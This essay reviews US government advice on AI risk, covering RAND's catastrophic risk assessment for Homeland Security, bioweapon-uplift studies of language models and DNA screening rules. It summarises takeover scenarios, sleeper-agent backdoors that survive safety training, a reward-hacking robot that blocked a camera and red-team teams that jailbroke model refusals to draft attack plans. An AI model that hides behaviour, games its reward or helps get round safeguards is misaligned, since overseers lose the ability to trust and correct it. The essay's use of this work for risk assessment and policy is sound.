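Under the new order, the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. These tests measure danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but they cover only hacking, while Biden's definition had also included biological weapons and models that deceive their operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some tasks in the two orders were similar, and described a shift from AI safety toward security. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That comes close to the red light that Alstott had described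 to Hassan, although Executive Order 14409 contains no such power. Nothing in either document suggests that RAND helped with the new order.

Biden's order is no longer in force, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold and wording. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

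## The catastrophic risk assessment RAND wrote for Homeland Security

In 2023, the year its staff helped with Biden's executive order, RAND also took on a study of catastrophic risk that Congress had ordered and the Department of Homeland Security paid for. RAND's center for the department, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), published its assessment of six dangers in October 2024. The center found too little evidence to say how likely an AI catastrophe was, and no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humans within 30 years.

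### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of that year's defense authorization act. Under its definitions in the U.S. Code, global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Neither definition sets a number of deaths.

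The Act gives six examples of such threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". It does not mention AI, but Homeland Security's request to RAND did. RAND took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

Congress told the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the department, to coordinate the assessment with officials across the government. They had to report to four congressional committees within a year, and then every ten years. The report had to include expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It also had to estimate the risk from each major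 threat "where reasonably feasible and credible", a qualification that does not apply to the total.

The department's Science and Technology Directorate commissioned the study from HSOAC through a task order, and FEMA joined the request. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the results on October 31, ten months after the due date for the department's own report to Congress, which the study was supposed to inform. Like Gladstone's, the study carried a disclaimer that its findings did not necessarily reflect the department's views.

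### Why RAND did not give a total

Nineteen people are named on *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). They searched research databases with set keywords and summarized the unclassified literature on each danger. They did not run experiments or convene a panel of forecasters. Two reviewers checked the work, including Baruch Fischhoff of Carnegie Mellon University, a well-known researcher on how people judge risk. The department's customer surveys do not provide this kind of expert check.

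For each danger, the team asked the same questions about its causes, consequences, likelihood and possible remedies, and about the quality of the evidence. It considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Including the last two meant that an event could count as a catastrophe if it killed relatively few people but stopped governments and economies from working.

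The study gives probabilities for some dangers but does not rely on them. Willis and colleagues argued that the evidence on several dangers was too thin to support reliable probabilities, and that asking experts for estimates would not help much with a risk as new as AI. They also thought that ranking such different dangers by a single number would hide more than it revealed, while describing how each catastrophe might unfold would at least show officials where to intervene.

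The total risk from the six dangers was hard to estimate. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would strike within 30 years would be 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − p₆), where each p is one danger's 30-year probability. The study has fairly good figures for two of these. A supereruption has an annual probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.2 percent over 30 years. An asteroid about 3 kilometers across hits roughly once in 10 million years, or three chances in a million over 30 years. But published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 percent, and the study has no figure of its own for AI, so the total would depend almost entirely on whose guesses went into the formula. The dangers are also not independent, since RAND's main claim about AI is that it makes some of the others worse.

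These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but weaker reasons to leave out a range, which would have shown Congress how far the experts disagreed and about what. Congress had asked for expert estimates, which are judgments. RAND left the 30-year total out of its list of the tasks it took on from the Act.

### From software errors to catastrophe

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop wrote the chapter on AI. They start from the observation that AI, unlike an asteroid or a virus, has no physical effect of its own. It does harm mainly by amplifying other dangers, "like pouring gas on a fire". They describe two categories of risk. The first is weaponization risk, in which people use AI to bring about a catastrophe. In the second, AI influences important systems in ways that conflict with human goals, which includes both loss of control and ordinary malfunctions.

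According to the chapter, such malfunctions can arise because designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on a substitute goal. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot to grab a ball and had a person judge its success through a camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing and earned the same reward. Systems can also fail when conditions differ from those in training, or when attackers tamper with them, which in one study required corrupting only 0.1 percent of the training data. Developers may not notice an error until a system is in use, and retraining does not always fix it.

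The clearest way the chapter gives for such errors to cause mass death is through nuclear weapons. An AI system that advises commanders might wrongly report an incoming attack, and a leader might retaliate. Or a government might trust its sensors and AI so much that it tried to destroy an enemy's whole nuclear force in a first strike. Kalra and Lathrop thought the least likely scenario was an AI system setting off a weapon by itself.

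The assessment's economic example is much smaller. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in a day. AI could cause losses across whole markets before anyone could step in, but whether this became a global catastrophe would depend on how fragile and connected the markets already were.

Willis and colleagues concluded that there was "simply inadequate evidence" that AI's effect on existing dangers would lead to global catastrophe within the study's time frame. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's remark that AI is about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are to cause one, and that this likelihood "seems high as it is".

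### The case against an AI takeover

The chapter gives two paragraphs to the possibility that AI takes power from humanity. It fairly summarizes the usual argument that a system much more capable than people might have goals that conflict with theirs, take resources to pursue those goals, and be too clever for anyone to stop. Kalra and Lathrop called the likelihood of this happening within 100 years unknowable, and found no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30.

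RAND's main objection was that nobody had explained what an AI system that escaped control would do to cause a catastrophe. It called the scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". Many accounts of AI takeover are indeed vague about the final steps. But the same chapter had just described how AI could mislead nuclear commanders, disable power grids and help design pathogens. An escaped system could use any of these methods, so the missing step was less mysterious than RAND suggested. However, RAND lacked evidence that a system would escape control in the first place.

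The 30-year claim also has thin support. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a study of whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities were an illusion created by how researchers measured them. Neither addresses whether AI could take over by 2054. The chapter also cites *Sleeper Agents*, though not in its discussion of takeover. In that experiment, researchers trained models to have a hidden harmful behavior and found that safety training could make the models better at hiding it. This is modest evidence about loss of control because it shows that a known fault can survive an attempt to remove it, but it does not show that models would develop a desire for power.

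Elsewhere in the assessment, RAND warns that "low confidence is not a proxy for low probability". Readers could easily forget this when they reach the phrase "no compelling evidence". According to the chapter, researchers had done little empirical work or rigorous modeling, so the lack of evidence offers little reassurance.

The chapter dismisses AI takeover as a philosophical exercise, which is evidence that RAND's leaders and donors did not determine its conclusions. The study thanks Jason Matheny, RAND's president, for advice on managing global and emerging risks, and Jeff Alstott for introductions to scholars. Both men had warned officials about AI, and RAND had taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy for related work. However, the chapter describes Biden's executive order as a step toward safer AI without mentioning that RAND had helped to draft it.

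### Conflicting statements about timing

The Act called for an assessment of whether each risk would rise or fall over ten years. The assessment gives several answers for AI. In the AI chapter, the opening table states that the risks "will continue to grow", while the text states that they "might increase". A table in the concluding chapter lists the trend as "Increasing", but the text beside it puts AI in a category of its own because the uncertainties were too large to judge any change with confidence.

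These statements can be reconciled. RAND says that AI can do harm in more ways as it spreads and improves, but that better safety methods and regulation could reduce the risk by an unknown amount. Even so, officials could quote the table to argue for acting or the text to argue for waiting.

The chapter left open how fast AI would improve. It reported that some researchers expected large gains from bigger models and more data, while others expected a shortage of data or diminishing returns. It described existing systems as "narrow AI" that worked in a single cognitive domain, though a page earlier it had said that language models were general-purpose and could learn many tasks. JASON had relied on the same distinction between narrow and general AI seven years earlier, but "narrow" was already a poor description of GPT-4, which the chapter names.

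The assessment did report some expert estimates. In surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. A similar survey in 2019 got 2 percent. In another study, 80 participants, many of whom had a background in existential risk, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. These figures are opinions, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to study it. But the estimate for 2050 is almost exactly the kind the Act requested, and it is far higher than the assessment's figures for asteroids or supervolcanoes.

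Gladstone had reached a much more alarming conclusion eight months earlier, partly because it relied on anonymous interviews with people inside AI companies. RAND's sources were mostly public, so readers could check them, but published research lags behind work inside the companies. Neither method could establish how likely a catastrophe was.

### How the evidence on asteroids differs

The assessment's chapter on asteroids shows what a well-understood catastrophic risk looks like.

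| | Asteroid impact | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past events | Craters and geological evidence, including the impact that killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago | No global catastrophe; smaller failures such as Knight Capital's |
| Frequency | About once a century for objects 30 meters across, once in 100,000 years for 300 meters, once in 10 million years for 3 kilometers | No estimate of its own; surveys of opinion |
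| How harm occurs | Blast, heat and debris, which depend on size, speed, composition and location | Several routes, mostly through human decisions |
| Monitoring | Astronomers have found most large asteroids, and none of those threatens Earth for at least a century | How to monitor systems in use remains an open question |
| Next ten years | Constant or falling risk | "Increasing" in a table, too uncertain to judge in the text |

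The average intervals between asteroid impacts are uncertain by about a factor of two, while informed people disagree by far more about the risk from AI. Astronomers can also predict a known asteroid's path decades ahead and test their methods against smaller events. In 2013 an object exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring more than 1,000 people, and astronomers learned from it about blast effects and gaps in detection.

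But unlike an asteroid, AI developers, governments and criminals react to what other people do, and in that respect AI is closer to nuclear war. Observation has not produced a reliable probability of nuclear war, but governments plan for it because they know from physics and from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what the weapons do. For AI, there is neither a reliable probability of catastrophe nor an agreed account of the damage it could do. Researchers could improve that account without waiting for a disaster, for example by testing whether AI systems can carry out particular steps in an attack.

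The difference in evidence affected the advice. For asteroids, RAND could discuss telescopes, spacecraft to deflect an object, evacuation and stockpiles. For AI, it suggested safer design, human oversight, monitoring, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and perhaps a pause in development. It considered response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knew which catastrophe to prepare for. This was an odd conclusion to give FEMA, whose main work is response and recovery. If AI mostly amplifies the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, many preparations for those disasters would help whether or not AI played a part.

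### Pielke's reading

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticized exaggerated claims about climate change, reviewed the assessment two weeks after its release. In *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), he called it "well done" and an excellent starting point. He then focused on climate change, noting that RAND had not identified it as an existential risk.

He was right about that, but he stated the climate findings more firmly than RAND had. He wrote that the risks were local and regional, "not global". In the passage he quoted, RAND wrote only that any one mechanism "might not rise to the level" of a global catastrophe. RAND also put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1 percent and said such warming could have catastrophic consequences.

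Pielke made his own table applying the Act's definitions to the six dangers. Readers evidently want to know which threats could end humanity, and RAND's format leaves them to work that out themselves. He also presented the study as the US government's first assessment of catastrophic risk, although RAND states in its disclaimer that the study is not official policy. He argued more broadly that the greatest dangers may be those that get little attention. That could be a reason to study AI more, but he did not pursue the point.

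### Response plans without a deadline

After the assessment, the Act requires the department to add an annex to each of the federal government's joint disaster response plans, according to the U.S. Code. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The planners must assume that much critical infrastructure is gone, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the military is too busy or too damaged to help much.

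FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so officials can easily postpone the exercise and the report by delaying it.

FEMA has had little spare capacity for such planning. It rescinded its strategic plan in 2025, and GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) found that it had no overall strategic direction to guide its staffing. More than 4,300 employees left in fiscal 2025, 55 percent more than the year before. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the agency had four acting heads and no Senate-confirmed administrator, and in June 2026 it was still working on 1,079 open disaster declarations. GAO did not assess the catastrophe annexes, so its findings do not show how far FEMA has got with them, but they suggest that a plan without a deadline would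 have trouble competing for staff with the response to disasters such as hurricanes.

RAND's recommendations were also easy to set aside. It advised governments to assess catastrophic risks comprehensively, fund research and cooperate internationally, as many others had before. It also suggested developing plans "when" the assessments had adequate evidence behind them. For AI, an official could take this as permission to wait, although RAND separately advised adapting plans to uncertainties that research could not remove. Because the advice was so general, it would be hard to trace any later measure to the study. The assessment was also badly timed, since the administration that had commissioned it lost the White House less than a week after it came out.

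### What happens when the sponsor changes its mind

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut spending. HSOAC lost at least one order the next month. According to HigherGov, Homeland Security terminated a RAND study on climate change and critical functions almost 14 months before its planned end, and the order appeared on DOGE's termination list. Nothing in HigherGov's entry suggests that anyone objected to RAND's work on AI.

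Other orders continued. In May 2025, according to HigherGov, the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, gave the center a new order worth up to $1.8 million to study its emergency call centers. The entry cites an exception to the cost-cutting order for areas such as law enforcement, public safety and the military. In another HigherGov entry, the department treated a second order as exempt and extended its possible end date to November 2027. This suggests that whether an order continued depended more on the subject of the study than on who was doing it.

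GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, published in September 2026, reports that Homeland Security ended all or part of 438 contracts between January 20 and September 30, 2025. FEMA accounted for 139 of them and the Science and Technology Directorate, HSOAC's sponsor, for 40. The department had reviewed more than 17,000 contracts and sorted them into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other". Work required by law could count as mission essential, so the Act would have given a catastrophic risk study more protection than it would have had if an official had simply chosen to order it.

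From June 2025, the secretary also had to personally approve every commitment of $100,000 or more, which covered most serious studies. Officials told GAO that the rule had delayed some spending but made senior leaders more aware of where the money went. The next secretary dropped the rule in April 2026.

The savings were much smaller than the department advertised. It said the terminations could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs, but about 95 percent of this came from the maximum value of 30 information technology contracts, and the department then bought much of what they covered through other contracts. By March 2026 it had taken back a net $92 million from the terminated contracts. GAO does not name RAND or indicate that the department singled out advice on AI.

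The Pentagon also cut sources of independent analysis. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's priorities. The office, an internal think tank, had held a summer study on AI in 2016. Later in 2025 Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the weapons-testing office from 118 to 30 and ended its contractor support. He called much of that office's work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year, but a former director doubted that 30 people could do the job. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs, lost all its work for the weapons-testing office. Its president told employees it could not keep its current staffing levels, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

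Despite these cuts, the government still buys outside advice. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon gave another RAND center, the National Defense Research Institute, an order worth $452.5 million for research, modeling and wargames. That order is worth nearly as much as HSOAC's entire five-year contract. RAND can therefore survive losing some orders, but its researchers on a particular subject may still have to stop work.

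HSOAC is more exposed because it depends on one department. By July 2025, about two-thirds of the way through its contract, Homeland Security had committed $228 million of a possible $495 million, according to HigherGov. FEMA accounts supplied more than a quarter of the money in HigherGov's funding breakdown, so a weaker FEMA could mean less money for HSOAC. This dependence gives HSOAC a reason to avoid annoying the department, although nothing in the AI chapter shows that it affected the conclusions.

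The department can place new orders under the current contract until March 23, 2027, and work already ordered can continue after that. According to HigherGov, it has published a notice continuing its sponsorship of its other center, which MITRE runs. This suggests that the department still wants such centers, but not whether it will keep RAND's. The next assessment under the Act is due in December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but AI changed a great deal in the two years after RAND published the first assessment.

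## Outside advice on AI and biological weapons

RAND's assessment for Homeland Security found little experimental work on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and most of it concerned biological weapons. From early 2023, outside advisers tested whether language models could help people plan or make such weapons. One experiment compared teams with and without a model. The results ranged from alarming to reassuring, partly because the advisers tested different things. White House officials heard some of the alarming results first, from a consultant to the AI company Anthropic.

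### Gryphon's tests for Anthropic

Gryphon Scientific was a small consultancy that worked on laboratory safety and defenses against biological attack. Years earlier, it had written a study of risky virus research for the government. In February 2023, it began testing Anthropic's models at the company's request. Gryphon's founder, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, described the work to a Senate forum that December. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) is the fullest public account.

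Gryphon's virologists and microbiologists wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge a person would need at each stage of developing a biological weapon. They asked language models each question at least ten times, because a model's answer can change each time. The models made many mistakes and invented some answers, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once, and some critical ones nearly every time.

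The team then tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the errors would soon become rarer, and that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk.

The comparison across versions is the most useful part of this work, and Casagrande was right that models would keep improving. The question-and-answer test is harder to interpret because a novice, unlike a virologist, often can't tell which of ten answers is correct. Casagrande also acknowledged that the test did not show whether the knowledge was enough to help an attacker, or whether a search engine or library would have supplied it just as well.

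### A paid tester at the White House

In the spring of 2023, months before the Senate forum, Casagrande brought a box of test tubes to a White House briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held ingredients that someone could in principle assemble into a dangerous pathogen, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. A longer extract from the story, posted on a chemist's blog in *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), identifies the chatbot as Anthropic's Claude and the contents as synthetic DNA, which was not infectious without skilled laboratory work. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had bought the DNA for the demonstration.

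The blogger was unimpressed and thought university libraries were a much better source for anyone who wanted to build a weapon. The box was weak evidence about the risk from chatbots, since nobody had shown that an amateur could use its contents. It was better evidence about how easily DNA can be bought, because Esvelt had obtained the material without much trouble, although a supplier would be likely to trust a respected biologist.

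Anthropic had let Casagrande brief the government as he saw fit. This is to the company's credit, but it also means that officials needed its consent to learn what its tester had found. The government did not procure the briefing, so no contracting officer had to consider whether Gryphon's work for Anthropic was a conflict of interest.

Such a conflict could bias a tester's findings in either direction. A company might want its tester to play down the danger of its product. But Anthropic was already warning Congress about biological weapons, and it presented itself as unusually careful. According to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), people often cited the danger as a reason for caution about open models. Limits on publishing models would have hurt some of Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, which keeps its weights private.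 Gryphon was building a business in testing models, and its natural customers were developers and officials worried about the danger.

None of this shows that Casagrande exaggerated, and he was frank about the gaps in his statement to the senators. The problem for the government was that it could not easily get a second opinion. Anthropic had paid for more than 150 hours of testing and declined to discuss the findings with Semafor. There are good reasons not to publish a list of questions about making weapons, but the tester's independence matters more when outsiders can't check the work. An agency could have asked for the same access for a tester that had no AI developers as clients.

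In April 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets. Edwards (2024) reported that the price was undisclosed and that the two companies planned to develop AI applications for public health and emergency preparedness through Deloitte's federal health practice. Officials who wanted the Gryphon team's advice would now be hiring a very large consultancy, and might have to consider the interests of many more clients.

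### RAND's experiment with 15 teams

Gryphon's tests had no comparison group, and RAND set out to run a study that had one. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reported the results in January 2024. No agency had commissioned the study. RAND paid for it with income from its operations and with gifts from supporters whom the report does not name. Jeff Alstott oversaw the program the study was part of. He had told senators in September 2023 that existing models could assist biological attacks.

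RAND recruited 45 people, 27 from its own staff and 18 from Gryphon, and put them in teams of three. The main experiment had 12 teams and four fictional scenarios, such as a doomsday cult planning a global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two language models, labeled A and B. RAND assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for an attack, and did no laboratory work.

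Eight judges scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After the first round of scoring, they spent two days discussing their disagreements and then scored the plans again. RAND multiplied the two measures and took the square root to get a "viability" score. A plan that scored 5 on one measure and 1 on the other would get only 2.2, because an attack must be feasible in both respects to succeed.

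| Average score | Internet only | Internet and a model | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these comes close. The teams with a model did slightly worse overall, and no team in either group wrote a plan the judges considered satisfactory.

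Twelve plans are too few to show much, though. RAND's figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 for the difference in viability, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The experiment makes a large benefit from the models unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that confirming one as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, though the standard formula gives an even larger number.

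The models' safeguards also affected the result. Model A refused so many questions that most of its users went back to searching the web. Model B answered more questions, but its users spent time checking its answers and getting around its refusals. RAND measured how much help people could get from two products with their safeguards on, which may be much less than the models could otherwise provide. It did not test a model without safeguards or one retrained for the purpose.

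Differences between the teams seem to have mattered more than access to a model. RAND ran three extra teams, all with a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their scores were the lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third, which was skilled in "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), scored highest, mostly because its members read the scientific literature carefully. However, only four judges scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion after which the other plans' scores had dropped by more than half a point on average.

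Four of the eight judges worked for the organizations that had supplied the participants, two for RAND and two for Gryphon. The report does not say whether the judges knew which teams had used a model.

Casagrande described the experiment to the senators a month before RAND published it. He said that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", but that the finding was preliminary because there were so few teams. The published data do not support "significantly". Teams with Model A scored 0.88 points higher on operations, but with a p-value of 0.14, and the advantage shrinks to 0.31 points when Model B's teams are included. A senator who read only the statement would have been more worried than the final report justified.

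RAND's summary went too far in the other direction by placing the planning of biological attacks "beyond the existing capability frontier" of the models, a stronger claim than finding no significant difference in a small sample. RAND was more careful in the conclusion, where it acknowledged that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Both the study and RAND's later assessment for Homeland Security were much less alarming than what RAND's leaders had told officials.

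### Why RAND's 2025 paper gave a different answer

In 2025 RAND published a much more alarming paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey argued that earlier safety assessments had created a false sense of security. They held long dialogues with three models from 2024, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which scientists first did in 2002. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon.

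Most of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that it matters especially in biology because living material is fragile. If she is right, a chatbot's explanation of every step won't be enough for a novice to succeed in the lab.

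Brent and McKelvey replied that people overrate this barrier. They pointed to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and to scientists' efforts to document how they construct viruses. They argued that text can convey much of what a beginner needs.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can do difficult chemistry from written instructions. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the material can die or change, and one success reveals little about how often such attempts fail. RAND's 2024 report gives the counterexample of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological attacks failed because its members did not understand the bacterium they were using. It also cites a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. But these attackers had no AI, so the history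 is a poor guide if models can replace an experienced colleague.

The models, the question and the method all changed between the two RAND publications.

| | Casagrande, on Gryphon's tests | Mouton and colleagues | Brent and McKelvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2023 | Two unnamed models of summer 2023 | Three models of 2024 |
| Question | Can a model answer questions about weapons correctly? | Does a model improve an attack plan, compared with the internet alone? | Can a model guide someone accurately through a laboratory procedure? |
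| Comparison group | None, but older versions of the models | Four teams with the internet only | None |
| Laboratory test | No | No | No |
| Answer | Often, and improving | No measurable improvement | Yes |

RAND changed both its question and its method, which is enough to explain the different answers. In 2023, Gryphon had also found model guidance accurate, while RAND's teams got no measurable benefit from it. The 2025 paper is closer to Gryphon's work than to RAND's own experiment and has the same weakness as Gryphon's, because a model can be accurate without adding much to what people can already find. RAND could have repeated the 2024 experiment with the newer models and more teams to learn how much those models had changed the risk.

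The two publications also have different standing within RAND. The 2024 one is a research report with several named outside reviewers. The 2025 one began as a working paper and was later published in a series that RAND describes as presenting "perspectives on timely policy issues". Both carry RAND's name, so officials can quote the 2024 report for reassurance or the 2025 paper to support action. In the version they posted in June 2025, Brent and McKelvey called for better tests but thought it might already be too late for such tests to help.

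The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, provides other evidence that the models did change. It found that models had advanced substantially since May 2024 in tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons, but noted that much of the key evidence was confidential. In 2024 Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, began testing how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). These tests come closer to the disputed question because they concern what people can do in a laboratory.

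Other reviewers remained unconvinced. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that, as of late 2024, Congress's National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology saw no meaningful increase in risk from AI over existing sources of information. Sara Hooker and other researchers, some of them at the AI company Cohere, found the studies in this field immature and often speculative, and saw no immediate risk. Cohere sells language models, so its staff also had a stake in the conclusion.

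These judgments concern models that are now well out of date. In June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested seven AI agents on specialized biological software (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026). They found that the agents could begin to operate the software, which might lower the expertise an attacker needs, and recommended further testing of whether agents can design anything dangerous. RAND's reassuring 2024 result was sound for the two 2023 products it covered, but officials should not rely on it for 2026 models.

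### Two studies ordered by the executive order

Biden's 2023 executive order required the Defense Department to commission an assessment of AI and biological weapons from the National Academies, and required the Department of Homeland Security to write its own.

The Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. The committee focused more on AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that design proteins, than on chatbots. It found that these tools could design relatively simple things, including individual toxic molecules, but offered only limited help in modifying an existing virus to make it more dangerous. No available tool could design an entirely new virus, and the data needed to train such a tool did not exist.

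The committee also concluded that turning any design into a working agent still required people, equipment and laboratory skill, which AI did not supply. It recommended that the government monitor the tools and the kinds of data that would make them more dangerous, and keep investing in AI for biology because of its benefits for medicine and defense against outbreaks.

New work soon tested the finding about viruses. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory, reported that AI models had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Park (2026), in *Anthropic Tightens and Loosens Fable 5 Biology Safeguards on the Same Day*, reported that their paper came out in a journal on August 7, 2026, the day Anthropic changed its biology safeguards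 for Claude Fable 5.

The Academies' statement about what AI could design was therefore out of date within six months, at least for very simple viruses. The committee's explanation for it has held up better. The researchers started from a small, thoroughly studied phage with many known relatives, so they had the kind of data that the committee said was missing for more dangerous viruses. They also excluded viruses that infect humans from the models' training data. The result makes the committee's advice to watch the data more urgent, though it does not show that AI can design a human pathogen. It also shows that statements about what AI can't do may quickly become outdated, which is a problem for an institution whose studies often take more than a year.

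Homeland Security finished its report in April 2024 and published it in June. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote the report after consulting AI companies, national laboratories, academics and independent model testers. The office judged that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every skill level, and warned that gaps in existing rules on biological and chemical security would matter more as AI spread. It gave no probabilities and ran no experiment. It mostly recommended guidelines, information sharing, and closer cooperation among agencies, developers and laboratories.

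The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because Homeland Security described how the danger could grow, while the Academies assessed what the tools could do at the time. Both described the physical work of making a weapon as a point where governments could intervene. Homeland Security was not a neutral judge, because its office for countering such weapons had an interest in the threat being taken seriously. The Academies had less to gain, but their report came out two months after Trump revoked the order that called for it.

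### From test tubes to rules on DNA orders

The clearest policy result in this area is the screening of DNA orders, in which suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. The idea long predates the worry about chatbots. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups began to develop safeguards. By the mid-2000s, companies could use screening software voluntarily. Advisers on AI later gave officials a new reason to act on the idea, and perhaps a sense of urgency.

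On April 29, 2024, the White House science office released the screening framework that Biden's order had called for, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). The framework applied to federally funded life sciences research and required suppliers to attest that they followed it, according to the forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

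The Trump administration kept the idea behind the framework but interrupted the policy. On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework in Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, but the August deadline passed without a new version. Staff cuts early in Trump's second term also depleted the White House biological security team, which had as many as 30 people by the end of Biden's term, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

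Pressure to act grew in June 2026, when an open letter called on Congress to make screening mandatory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter. Life scientists and former White House officials also signed, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The AI executives had little to lose because they were asking for rules on another industry. The DNA companies' support carries more weight because the rules would bind them, although firms that already screen would also benefit if competitors had to bear the same cost. Later that month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking the White House science office whether it planned tighter rules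 and what authority it needed from Congress.

The White House finally issued a new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes it as much stricter than the one it replaced. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

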